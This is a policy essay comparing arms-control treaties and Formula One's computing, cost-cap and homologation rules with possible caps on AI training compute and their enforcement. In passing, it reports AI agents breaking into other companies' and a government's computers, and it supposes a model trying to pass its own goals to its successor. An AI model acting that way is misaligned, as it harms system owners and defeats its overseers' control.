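In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman examine why rival states seldom agree to limit their arms. Two states that build up their forces against each other often end up with the same balance of power as before, but poorer. They should be able to agree to keep that balance at a lower cost.

Coe and Vaynman think the main obstacle is verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping to a limit. Inspectors have to see enough to satisfy their government that the other side is not cheating, but their government can also use what they see to plan an attack. There may be no level of inspection that reveals enough to reassure one state but little enough to be safe for the other. In that case the two cannot make a deal, even if both want one.

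Coe and Vaynman's cases include Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and mostly did, but it kept obstructing the inspectors. Saddam Hussein feared that they would help the United States find and overthrow him. He had some reason to, because American intelligence officers used the inspections to spy, and in 1998 the United States bombed the forces that protected him. So Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed without making itself more vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem among the great powers between the world wars and in the Cold War. They calculate that these three arms races account for almost 40% of all the arming in the world over two centuries. Distrust and domestic politics surely mattered in these cases too, and their effects are hard to separate from those of inspection.

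The theory applies uncomfortably well to AI. Inspectors who toured a country's data centres would learn where its chips are, and therefore what to bomb or sabotage. They might also copy a model's weights or discover what the intelligence agencies were working on. Counting the chips would not be enough, because inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, which is what their owner most wants to hide. Scher and colleagues admit that verification under their proposed treaty could leak sensitive information, but think the danger of racing is worse.

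Engineers hope to solve this with checks that reveal very little, such as one Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. During training, chips save occasional snapshots of the model's weights, and the developer later declares what data and program it used between one snapshot and the next. An inspector reruns randomly chosen intervals on a computer that both sides trust, to check that each ends at the declared snapshot. If a developer had lied about one interval in ten, rerunning 20 random intervals would have an 88% chance of exposing at least one lie. The inspector only needs to learn whether the results match and never has to see the model.

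It is hard to build a computer that American and Chinese officials would both trust with their most valuable secrets. Even a perfect check on declared chips does not cover chips in an undeclared building.

### What happened to the limit on battleships

The great powers once agreed to cap a technology they all thought decisive. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and battlecruisers. New ships could not displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty also capped each country's total tonnage, at 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The countries agreed to start almost no new battleships for ten years and scrapped dozens of ships, some half built.

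The treaty had no inspectors and at first didn't need them, because a battleship took years to build in one of a few large shipyards, where foreign naval officers and spies could hardly miss it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, each side could be fairly sure the others were complying without exposing much of its own navy. A very large data centre resembles a battleship in this respect.

The limits soon led navies to put their effort into other kinds of ships. The treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns and did not restrict their number. Most existing cruisers were smaller, but the navies built dozens at or near the maximum, which became a standard design. The United States and Japan also turned unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, which proved more useful in the next war than the battleships the treaty had restricted. A treaty that caps training compute could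 similarly lead developers to put their best people to work on algorithmic efficiency, getting more capability from the same amount of compute.

Countries cheated most on the limits that were hardest for outsiders to check. Anyone could count a country's ships, but outsiders couldn't weigh them. When Italy's cruiser Gorizia had to enter a British dock at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British found that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit. Japan understated the weight of its Mogami-class cruisers and designed them so that it could later replace their 6-inch guns with 8-inch ones, which it did in 1939, after leaving the naval treaties.

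The ratios caused the most lasting resentment. Japan had asked for 70% of American tonnage and settled for 60%, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. Many Japanese officers never accepted the lower figure. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty expired two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship Yamato, which had 18-inch guns and nearly twice the treaty's weight limit. Its designers had started work while the treaty was still in force.

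An AI treaty would face the same choice between equal limits and a ratio. If both countries had to stop at the same level, the United States would give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If the treaty preserved the lead, China would have the same grievance Japan had. An AI treaty could also end more suddenly than the naval one did. The AI Futures Project points out that chips would pile up during a long slowdown, and that both sides could use them all for training at once if the agreement collapsed. Japan, by comparison, needed four years to build the Yamato. The project has suggested an arrangement in which each side could destroy the other's chips if the other broke the agreement, but both countries would have to make their own data centres vulnerable.

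The naval treaty still saved a lot of money and restrained battleship construction for over a decade. Most supporters of pacing AI would be very happy with limits that lasted ten years.

### How much training a treaty would allow

The strictest detailed proposal comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to destroy humanity. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those above 10²². The ban would stop new models on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, though people could keep using existing ones. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or chips of equal power, outside a monitored facility. Because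 better algorithms would let developers do more with less compute, the agreement would also restrict some AI research.

Other designs set looser limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, while Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre would each set the ban at 10²⁷ and require a licence from 10²⁵. Four others name no threshold. Three of these, published in 2025 by Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues, concentrate on how countries could check one another. All three include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, monitoring devices on or near the chips, and surprise inspections of suspicious places.

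Thresholds that differ a thousandfold reflect different guesses about which models are dangerous, but they also determine how small a secret project inspectors would have to find. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A hidden cluster whose chips ran at 35% of that speed would reach each limit in roughly the following time.

| Training ban | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
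|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 11 months | 33 days | 3 days | 8 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9 years | 11 months | 33 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 900 years | 91 years | 9 years | 11 months |

A cheat would have to hide about 100,000 chips to break the 10²⁷ limit within a year, but only 100 to break the 10²⁴ limit. The stricter limit prevents more of the dangerous models but is far harder to enforce. The 16-chip rule is meant to close that enforcement gap, since 16 chips would need almost six years to reach 10²⁴.

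### Where a country could hide its chips

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, an agreement has to keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find hidden chips. They think the first two tasks are manageable. If other checks failed, inspectors could cut the power to a monitored building. Only a handful of companies make new chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, so inspectors could track them from the factory.

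A cap on AI capability is weakest against hidden chips. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a fairly small building, so it can usually be spotted in satellite images. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

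Their figure of 10,000 chips rests mainly on this one program and assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government could put a cluster under a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Ownership records help limit how many chips a government could secretly control. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to ordinary businesses that had no reason to announce them. But a single government that secretly controlled all of them could pass even the 10²⁷ limit in about a month.

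The search also gets harder with time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a cluster that was ten times too small to build a dangerous model would be large enough a little over two years later. A treaty would have to keep lowering its compute threshold, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller buildings.

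Nobody has yet shown that the whole system would work between hostile states. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen if one caught the other cheating. Several of the monitoring devices exist only as designs or prototypes, and no government has tested them against an opponent as skilled and patient as the officers who opened the sample bottles in Sochi.

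### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about a cap. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that they had just held their first dialogue on the subject. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also announced a channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026) notes that the announcement left out when the channel would start, which incidents would count and what each side would have to disclose.

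On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would be useful groundwork for a capability cap, since two countries cannot keep to the same limit if they measure capability differently.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the two sides had agreed in principle to explore the incident channel, which sounds weaker than what the White House had announced in September. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written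 statement from the talks includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. A day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ reports that he gave no details. The promise was still a change for Trump, who had repeatedly argued that regulation would help China.

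Even the incident channel needs work that neither government has finished. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. An AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be an obvious candidate, and Australia has already alleged that an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal.

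Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the present relationship allows, because China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up. The Cold War offers a little more hope. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles in 1972. By then each could count the other's launchers by satellite, without sending inspectors.

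## Adapting cost caps and computing limits

A government could limit its own developers with or without a treaty, but it would first have to decide what to ration and how to count it. Formula One rations both money and computing. Its cost cap is better known, but its limit on computing is the closest thing in sport to a compute quota.

Formula One's cost cap began in 2021. *Examining Formula One's cost cap* (Leigh, 2023) recounts that in 2019 Mercedes spent about $484 million and won the championship, while Williams spent $141 million and finished last. Every team now has the same ceiling, which is $215 million for 2026 according to Autosport's *Why under the F1 cost cap regulatory mistakes carry compound interest*. The cap covers nearly all spending that affects the car's performance, but excludes some items, such as the salaries of the drivers and the three best-paid staff, and the engine,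 which has its own rules. Teams report their spending every six months to FIA staff, who can refer a suspected breach to independent judges. Overspending by less than 5% is a minor breach, and a larger excess is a material one. Penalties range from a reprimand to exclusion. Red Bull exceeded the cap by 1.6% in 2021 and was fined $7 million and lost a tenth of its aerodynamic testing.

### How Formula One limits simulation

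Aerodynamic engineers usually test a new car wing on a computer before they build it. The program divides the air around a digital car into small cells and calculates how air moves between them. A team with more computing power can test more wings or study each one in finer detail, so without a limit the richest team could gain an advantage by buying the most computers.

Article F4 of the FIA's *2026 Formula 1* (2026), the sport's operational regulations, divides the year into six testing periods of about eight to ten weeks each. In each period, a team on the standard allowance may make 320 wind tunnel runs, simulate 2,000 new designs and use 6 million units of computing. The number of units that a simulation uses is

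cores × seconds × clock speed in GHz ÷ 3,600.

A core is the part of a processor that carries out instructions, and its clock speed is how many billion cycles it runs per second. Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours, so a core running at 1 GHz for an hour uses one unit. Eight weeks is 1,344 hours, so a 3 GHz core that runs the whole time uses 4,032 units. The allowance of 6 million units is enough for about 1,490 such cores, or only a dozen or so large modern servers. An even split over 2,000 designs gives each one 3,000 units, enough to run 250 of these cores for four hours.

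The formula measures a team's use of hardware, regardless of how much useful work the hardware does. Time that the cores spend waiting for data from one another counts in full. If a team runs its processors above their standard speed, the FIA counts the highest speed they could reach in that mode.

Allowances also depend on results. The champion gets 70% of the standard amount, and each lower place gets five percentage points more, up to 115% for the tenth team. Any team below tenth and any newcomer also get 115%. With 3 GHz cores, the champion could keep about 1,040 running and the tenth team about 1,710. The previous year's final positions determine the allowances for the first three periods, and the current standings determine those for the other three.

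To make this enforceable, the rules require each team to declare the computers it will use for the main calculation, including their location, processor model and number of cores. Each team must report its use within 14 days of the end of each period, in a format the FIA prescribes. It must also store the digital shape of every car it simulates for at least 24 months, unless the FIA agrees to earlier deletion, so that someone can later check how many designs it really tried. Independent inspectors visit occasionally, and the FIA adds their recommendations to the article.

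A team that exceeds a limit loses at least ten times the excess from its later allowances. In the FIA's example, a team that makes 325 wind tunnel runs when its limit is 320 loses 50 runs for the extra five, so it may make only 270 in the next period. With computing, a 2% excess would remove a fifth of the next allowance and a 10% excess would remove all of it. If a run or a unit of computing is worth as much next period as it is now, a team that cheats loses more than it gains on average once the FIA catches more than one excess in ten.

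Reducing a developer's future computing allowance could work well as a penalty for exceeding an AI computing limit. A regulator could impose it without having to ruin the company or prove how much it gained. But a racing team that uses too much computing in March gains a slightly better wing, whereas an AI developer might gain a model that speeds up all its later research. Cutting the developer's allowance the next quarter might then be too late.

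The regulations also require every team to shut its factory for two weeks in the summer and for nine days from 24 December. During these shutdowns, the team's designers may not work on the car and its computers may not run simulations for it. Teams must tell their suppliers the dates so that they cannot outsource the work. A similar shutdown of AI research would have to restrict computers even more strictly than staff, because AI agents can continue the research while the staff are away.

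### The chip that beat the teraflop limit

The FIA's present unit replaced one that a chip maker had found a way around. The teams first limited aerodynamic testing by agreement among themselves. Autosport's *Formula 1's new aero restrictions for 2014* gives that limit as 60 hours of wind tunnel time a week or 40 teraflops of computing. For 2014 the FIA wrote a stricter limit into its regulations, under which the sum of hours and teraflops could not exceed 30.

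A teraflop is a trillion calculations per second, and these rules counted the calculations a processor could do in theory. The FIA's *2018 F1 Sporting Regulations* (2017), which still allowed this method for older machines, multiplied the number of cores by their clock speed and by the most calculations a core could do per cycle. Airflow simulations rarely reach that maximum because the processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so teams were using up their allowance on calculations their processors never made.

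Around 2012, AMD removed some of this unused capacity. AMD quotes Simon Williams, the head of aerodynamic software at Mercedes, who recalls that the company made a custom processor called "Fangio" that was "pushing the boundaries of the regulations". It was a modified server chip, the Opteron 6276, with reduced floating-point capacity. *Mercedes and AMD share how working together helped them win the 2020* (Saw, 2022) adds that AMD made the chip for Ferrari, which it sponsored, and limited each core to two calculations per cycle. This supposedly let Ferrari run up to four times as much simulation as its rivals.

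The formula shows how that might be possible. The FIA's 2018 rules rated some common Intel processors at eight calculations per cycle. A thousand such cores at 3 GHz would count as 24 teraflops, but the same number limited to two calculations per cycle would count as only 6. A team could therefore run four times as many of the limited cores. It would get four times the work only if the missing calculations had been completely useless, so the true advantage was probably smaller. Saw does not explain where the figure comes from.

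High Power Media's *CFD*, a trade article from the time, describes a more cautious hypothetical, in which a chip designed for Formula One loses 25% of its rated power but only 5% of its useful speed. In its example, a limit of 20 teraflops allowed a team 163 ordinary processors. The same limit would allow about 218 of the modified ones, which together would do the work of 207 ordinary processors. The team could then run about 27% more simulation (0.95 ÷ 0.75 = 1.27) without breaking the rules.

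High Power Media also complained that the limit wasted money. Teams replaced good computers with ones that scored better under the formula. They also avoided simulating how airflow changes from moment to moment because it used too much of their allowance, even though this method was more realistic and carmakers were adopting it.

An AI quota based on rated speed would have the same weakness. Developers may get only about 35% of their chips' rated speed when they train a model. Raising that to 45% would give a developer 29% more training under the same quota. Chip makers would also have a much stronger motive to help than AMD had, since AI developers are among their largest customers. Google even designs its own AI chips.

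### How the current rules close the gaps

The FIA has since dealt with the Fangio trick and several others. The table lists the main clauses and what a similar rule for AI would need.

| Way around the limit | What the FIA now does | What an AI quota would need |
|---|---|---|
| Use a chip with a low rating | Counts cores, time and clock speed, and allows only types of hardware that every team can obtain | A charge per chip-hour, with a published weight for each type of chip |
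| Declare a chip as slower than it is | Counts at least the manufacturer's standard speed | Weights based on independent tests |
| Move calculations to another processor | Requires the main calculation to run on the declared cores | A register of every cluster a developer uses, including rented ones |
| Ask another firm to run the simulation | Counts work by partners and contractors, and by anyone who later passes on the results | A count that includes subsidiaries, cloud partners and purchased training data |
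| Pool results with another team | Reserves the data for the team that acquired it | One shared quota for developers that exchange unpublished models or methods |
| Simulate a scale model, or water instead of air | Counts any simulation that reveals how air flows over the car | A definition based on what the work teaches the developer |

These clauses narrow the gap between the rule and what it is meant to limit, but they do not remove it. The 6 million units cover only the main calculation, not preparing the digital car beforehand or analysing the results afterwards. The regulations treat machine learning on past results as part of the analysis, so a team with a good AI model could perhaps use it to guess which wings are worth simulating and spend its units on those.

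A better processor still helps too. AMD reports in promotional material that Mercedes gained about 20% in efficiency when it replaced its old processors, at a time when it usually looked for gains of 1% or 2%. Williams said the aim was to get as much work as possible out of each clock cycle, and the FIA's unit doesn't measure work per cycle. The FIA can tolerate this because every team can buy the same processors.

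That solution suits a contest in which only relative performance matters. If every team simulates 20% more, the championship is as fair as before. But a capability cap is meant to limit absolute capability, so an improvement that every developer can buy undermines it more than one that only a single developer has. An AI regulator could therefore copy nearly all of the FIA's definitions, but would also have to lower the limit whenever chips improved.

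AI inspectors would also have less to look at. A racing inspector can open a stored simulation and see the shape of the car, but the records of an AI data centre might show only that thousands of chips were busy, and the inspector would have to ask what the work was for.

### A quota that divides a company's compute

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal would let a company use at most 5% of its compute to make models more capable, with 70% reserved for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. A company could still buy as many chips as it liked.

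The AI Futures Project foresaw a trick much like hiring another firm to run simulations. A developer could sell compute to a customer, have the customer use it to generate training data, and buy the data back. It could also train its next model on records of its customers' conversations. The project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on any data they keep from serving customers. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check whether developers followed both rules and whether the supposed outside customers were real.

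A company could meet the safety requirement by donating the compute to non-profit researchers. If it did the research itself, it would have to publish the results and the code, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal how its best model is built. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and would insist that the company publish anything that made models more capable.

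The project isn't sure that publication is the best approach, partly because companies might keep their most secret systems out of the research. It considers private research almost as good, provided auditors judge whether the work is really about safety. The auditors would also estimate how much the company could gain by using the results in its own models, and the government would set the required share based on that estimate.

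The shares are the second of four options. The first is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute for outside customers or leave it idle. It needs the least preparation, so the project sees it as a stopgap. Companies could generate training data before the pause, and their engineers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently during it. The third option, which would replace the shares, is the nine-month wait before a company may use a model for AI research. The fourth is the limit on estimated risk, which the project thinks would be best if assessors could estimate risk well.

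To compare these options, the project used its own model of AI progress. It assumed that the shares would take effect when companies reached Automated Coder, its term for the point at which they would rather dismiss all their human programmers than stop using AI. Project members' median forecasts for this point range from 2027 to 2030. The project also assumed that safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent directly on them, so companies would in effect still have 10% for capability work.

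In this model, the compute shares delay progress mostly while AI is still relatively weak. The nine-month wait slows progress less than the shares do at first, and more later. This is plausible, because using a nine-month-old model is a small handicap when models improve slowly but would be a serious one if they improved greatly every few months. By the project's own standard, its compute shares slow progress too early, since it would prefer most of the delay to come late, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can do more of the safety research.

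Another of the project's objections to the shares is that they treat safe and unsafe work alike. A company that catches its model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor ought to withdraw the model until the fault is fixed, but a compute limit gives the company no extra reason to do so. The limit might even discourage caution. If a safer training method needed ten times as much compute, a company with only a 5% share would find it very hard to use. A limit on risk could reward that company by letting it proceed faster.

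The project argues that a hostile government could not easily abuse the shares, because they apply equally to every large developer. If a company bribed officials to ignore a breach, the compute records could prove it, whereas nobody can prove that a risk assessor's judgement was dishonest. All project members support trying a moderate version now, with perhaps 5% to 20% of compute for published safety research, but they disagree about whether to begin aggressive limits before Automated Coder.

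The FIA's tenfold penalty would fit this scheme easily. Under a 5% cap, a company that used 5.3% of its compute for capability work in one quarter would lose ten times the excess, leaving it 2% for the next quarter.

### Why the same quota buys more every year

Formula One teams also learn to get more from each unit of computing, and the FIA helps by letting them run simulations outside the normal limits to improve their methods. For these simulations, they must use a car design they last simulated more than 30 months ago or one the FIA supplies. In the current regulations, the FIA promises to revise the limits from time to time as simulation advances. In 2018 it planned to revise them every three years.

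Three years would be far too long for AI. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a fixed quota buys as much after one year as three times the quota did at the start, and nine times as much after two. Different rates give very different results:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 times | 3 | 9 | 27 |
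| 6 times | 6 | 36 | 216 |

These rates cover the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which cites a 2024 study's estimate of a 2- to 6-fold yearly gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method, putting models that took different tests on a single scale. Its estimates are higher than the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. It would be reasonable to plan for a threefold yearly gain and prepare for a larger one.

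Efficiency might not improve at a steady rate, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain of about 3,360 times over a period for which an earlier study found 22,000 times. If the period is ten years, those totals equal annual gains of about 2.3 and 2.7 times, so the two estimates are closer than they look. But most of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from one change, the switch from an older neural network design to the transformer. A quota might therefore work for several years and then fail suddenly after a discovery of that size.

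The same paper found that the gain depends heavily on scale. For very small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the improvement over the decade may have been only about 20-fold. This gives some hope for a strict quota, because developers who can afford only small runs may benefit less from new methods and may find it harder to discover ones that work at large scale. But a quota would also give them a strong reason to look for better methods, just as the limit on battleships led navies to improve their cruisers. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

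Even a fixed quota would slow progress considerably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, developers' effective compute grows fifteenfold, and a fixed quota would reduce that to threefold. This is a drop from about 3.9 doublings a year to 1.6, so progress would continue at roughly 40% of its former rate. If efficiency instead grew twofold or sixfold a year, the figure would be about 30% or 53%. A constant quota could therefore be enough for a drafter who only wants to slow the growth of capability, but holding capability at a fixed level requires a quota that keeps shrinking.

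The AI Futures Project's shares would weaken sooner than a fixed quota, because 5% of a growing stock of chips is a growing amount of compute. Suppose a company now uses half its compute for research and development, and the rule cuts this to an effective 10%, a fivefold reduction. If efficiency triples every year, the company will be able to do as much research and development as before after about 18 months. If its stock of chips also doubles every year, this will take only 11 months. To counter the weakening, the project would have the government measure capabilities regularly and raise the required shares if models were improving too fast.

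It also matters which compute the rule counts. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, but its final training run probably used less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text and other data (pre-training), then teach it to do tasks well (post-training). Until late 2024, most used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods of teaching models to reason then made post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now match its old performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

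OpenAI could probably have trained GPT-5 legally under a limit set just below the compute used for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated the compute figures because OpenAI does not publish them, and it expected GPT-6 to need more compute again. It also thought that OpenAI's total compute for research and development rose in 2025, with estimated spending going from about $5 billion to $9 billion. OpenAI had spent less on GPT-5's final training run than on GPT-4.5's, but probably more on the experiments behind it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so a quota on final training runs would not have covered most of it.

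Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned in January 2025 that laws based on the scale of training would fail in this way. He thought the EU's wording, which refers to the cumulative compute used for training, might have to be read broadly to cover the new reasoning methods. He also relied on reports that larger pre-training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains, which people disputed even then. His warning does not depend on those reports, because GPT-5 shows that a change of method is enough to make such laws fail.

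A compute quota should cover everything a developer does to improve its models, including running experiments and producing training data. If the quota is meant to hold capability roughly constant, it should shrink automatically each year, to about a third of the previous year's level on current estimates, unless the regulator finds evidence for a different rate. An automatic reduction is safer than a promise to revise the figure later, because the limit will not become looser by default if the regulator is slow or under pressure.

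### Limiting dollars or limiting compute

A cost cap would avoid some of these difficulties. The regulator would not need to define a chip-hour or weight every new processor. The cap could also include researchers' salaries, so a developer could not get around it by hiring more people to work on efficiency. Accountants already know how to check spending, even if they are slow.

Money is a worse proxy for capability than compute because chips get cheaper. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses the traditional rule that hardware efficiency doubles about every two years. If that holds and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a fixed dollar budget provides 18 times as much effective compute after two years, compared with nine times as much for a fixed compute quota.

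High Power Media suggested a cost cap for Formula One because it would push teams to get the most useful work from each pound or euro. The FIA later adopted a cap and counted the teams' servers towards it, which is partly why Mercedes studied its processors carefully. This thrift is good for motor racing, because the teams save money and the racing is as good as before. But an AI developer that learned to build a stronger model for the same money would defeat the purpose of the cap.

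A company could also easily set its internal prices to stay under a cost cap. Google could charge its own AI researchers very little for chips it makes, while a smaller rival paid the market price. A regulator would have to work out a fair price for every such transfer. If the cap copied Formula One's exclusion of the best-paid staff, companies would have a reason to spend more of their money on a few famous researchers. If the cap applied in several countries, the same budget would hire more engineers in some than in others.

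A cost cap can also make mistakes harder to recover from. Before Formula One had a cap, a team that misread a technical rule could pay to build a new part. Now, as Autosport explains, any money it spends on the correction can't go toward making the car faster. Toto Wolff, who runs Mercedes, admitted that his team would have spent more to fix its troublesome 2022 car if the cap had allowed it.

For an AI developer, the mistake might be a model that turns out to be dangerous after months of training. A cap that counted the cost of retraining it would give the company a reason to patch the model and hope that works. The cap could exclude spending on safety, but companies would then try to label other work as safety. The publication rule in the AI Futures Project's proposal would help here too, because it gives companies a reason not to mislabel their work.

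Autosport also noted that the cap changes how teams respond to one another's tricks. A team that suspects a rival has found a clever reading of the rules can spend scarce money copying the idea or ask the FIA to ban it, and complaining is cheaper. AI companies under any kind of cap would have a similar reason to report one another. Their engineers know the field far better than most regulators do, so their reports could help enforcement a good deal, although some would only be attempts to hinder a competitor.

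On balance, compute is the better quantity to limit. Spending is more useful for deciding which companies the limit applies to, because a rough figure is enough for that, even if it is a few months old.

### Whether to handicap the leader

Formula One gives the champion the smallest aerodynamic testing allowance to cut costs and make the competition more equal, according to Formula 1's *How F1's new sliding scale aero testing rules work*. In 2021 the allowances ranged from 90% to 112.5% of a baseline, so the last team had 25% more than the first. The present scale, which began in 2022, gives it 64% more. The Race's *The aero restrictions each F1 team will face in 2026* reports that McLaren began 2026 with the smallest allowance because it had won the 2025 championship, while Alpine and the new Cadillac team began with the largest. Haas gained 32 wind tunnel runs and 200 simulated designs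 per period because it had dropped from sixth to eighth in the second half of 2025.

The handicap does not reliably bring the leader down. Red Bull won the 2022 championship, so it started 2023 with 70% of the baseline testing allowance, and its penalty for overspending removed a tenth of that. When Leigh wrote in July 2023, its drivers still held the first two places in the standings. A design that is already good may need less testing, and any effect of the handicap may appear only in the following year's car.

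AI developers are close enough in capability for a sliding scale like Formula One's to matter more. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of one another on their capability measure. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap was about four months of progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, having 64% more compute than the leader is equivalent to about five months of progress. Formula One's scale could therefore let a follower overtake the leader.

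Handicapping the leader has some advantages. It would make a cap easier for smaller companies to accept and counter the suspicion that the leaders want to shut them out. It would also slow the company most likely to reach a dangerous capability first. Followers would slow somewhat too, since they learn from the leader's models. Epoch AI expects anything the best models can do to be widely available in less than a year, often in models that anyone can run.

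However, narrowing the gap may itself be dangerous. In the model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager described earlier, developers cut safety sharply when they know they are close, and this matters most if a small lead decides the race. A handicap is meant to bring competitors closer together, which makes for better racing on a track but could increase the risk of disaster in that model.

The result would also depend on how careful the followers are. If a developer in fifth place takes fewer precautions than the leader, giving it more compute moves the frontier toward a less careful developer. A rule that assumed either leaders or followers were safer would be based on a guess. A company that is behind has a motive to take risks to catch up, but there is little direct evidence that followers are generally more reckless. The leaders have not been consistently careful either. In 2026, OpenAI's agents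 and Anthropic's models both broke into other companies' computers.

Giving lower-ranked developers more compute also requires a reliable way to rank them. A racing team will not lose on purpose to get a larger allowance, because each place in the championship is worth around $10 million, by Autosport's estimate. An AI developer could keep its best model out of the tests, rank third in public and collect the extra compute, while using that model for its own research. Auditors would have to test unreleased models before anyone could trust the ranking.

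It would be more sensible to base a developer's compute allowance on capability and safety than on rank. Developers well below a dangerous level of capability could have a generous quota, and all those approaching that level would have the same stricter quota, regardless of rank. A company could then earn more compute by satisfying auditors that its precautions were good. Smaller companies would still have room to grow, but they would not get extra help to overtake the leader at the most dangerous point.

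## Adapting homologation and inspection

If developers could earn more compute by taking good precautions, someone would have to judge the precautions. Formula One judges engine designs before they race, in a process called homologation. A similar process for AI could stop a developer from using a model that was too capable or too unreliable, however little compute the developer had used to train it.

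### How the FIA approves an engine

A Formula One engine combines a petrol engine with an electric motor and a battery. The FIA's *Technical Regulations* (2026) set out how a manufacturer gets one approved for 2026 to 2030.

1. The manufacturer submits a dossier that describes the engine's main elements and lists its minor parts. PlanetF1's *F1 2026 power unit homologation deadline explained as March 1 arrives* gives the deadline for 2026 as 1 March. One dossier covers every team the manufacturer supplies, and all of them get essentially the same engine with the same control software.

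2. The FIA checks the dossier against its rules and approves a satisfactory one within 14 days.

3. The manufacturer presents a complete engine that matches the dossier, and the FIA seals it as a reference.

4. From then on the manufacturer may change only what the rules list. Certain parts become open to improvement in certain years. A manufacturer may also ask to change a part for reliability, safety, cost or supply, with evidence of failures where appropriate. The FIA sends the request to rival manufacturers for comment, which is sensible, because a part that breaks less often may let a team run its engine harder.

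5. At a race, the manufacturer and the team must show, in whatever way the FIA asks, that the engine matches the dossier.

The procedure depends on rules that an inspector can check. For example, apart from the wheels and tyres, hardly any part of the car may extend more than 950 mm from its centre line. The FIA also wants physical evidence, so with few exceptions it does not accept a mechanical design whose legality an inspector could confirm only by examining software. If a team invents something the rules do not cover, the FIA may allow it until the end of the season and then ban it if it adds nothing to the sport.

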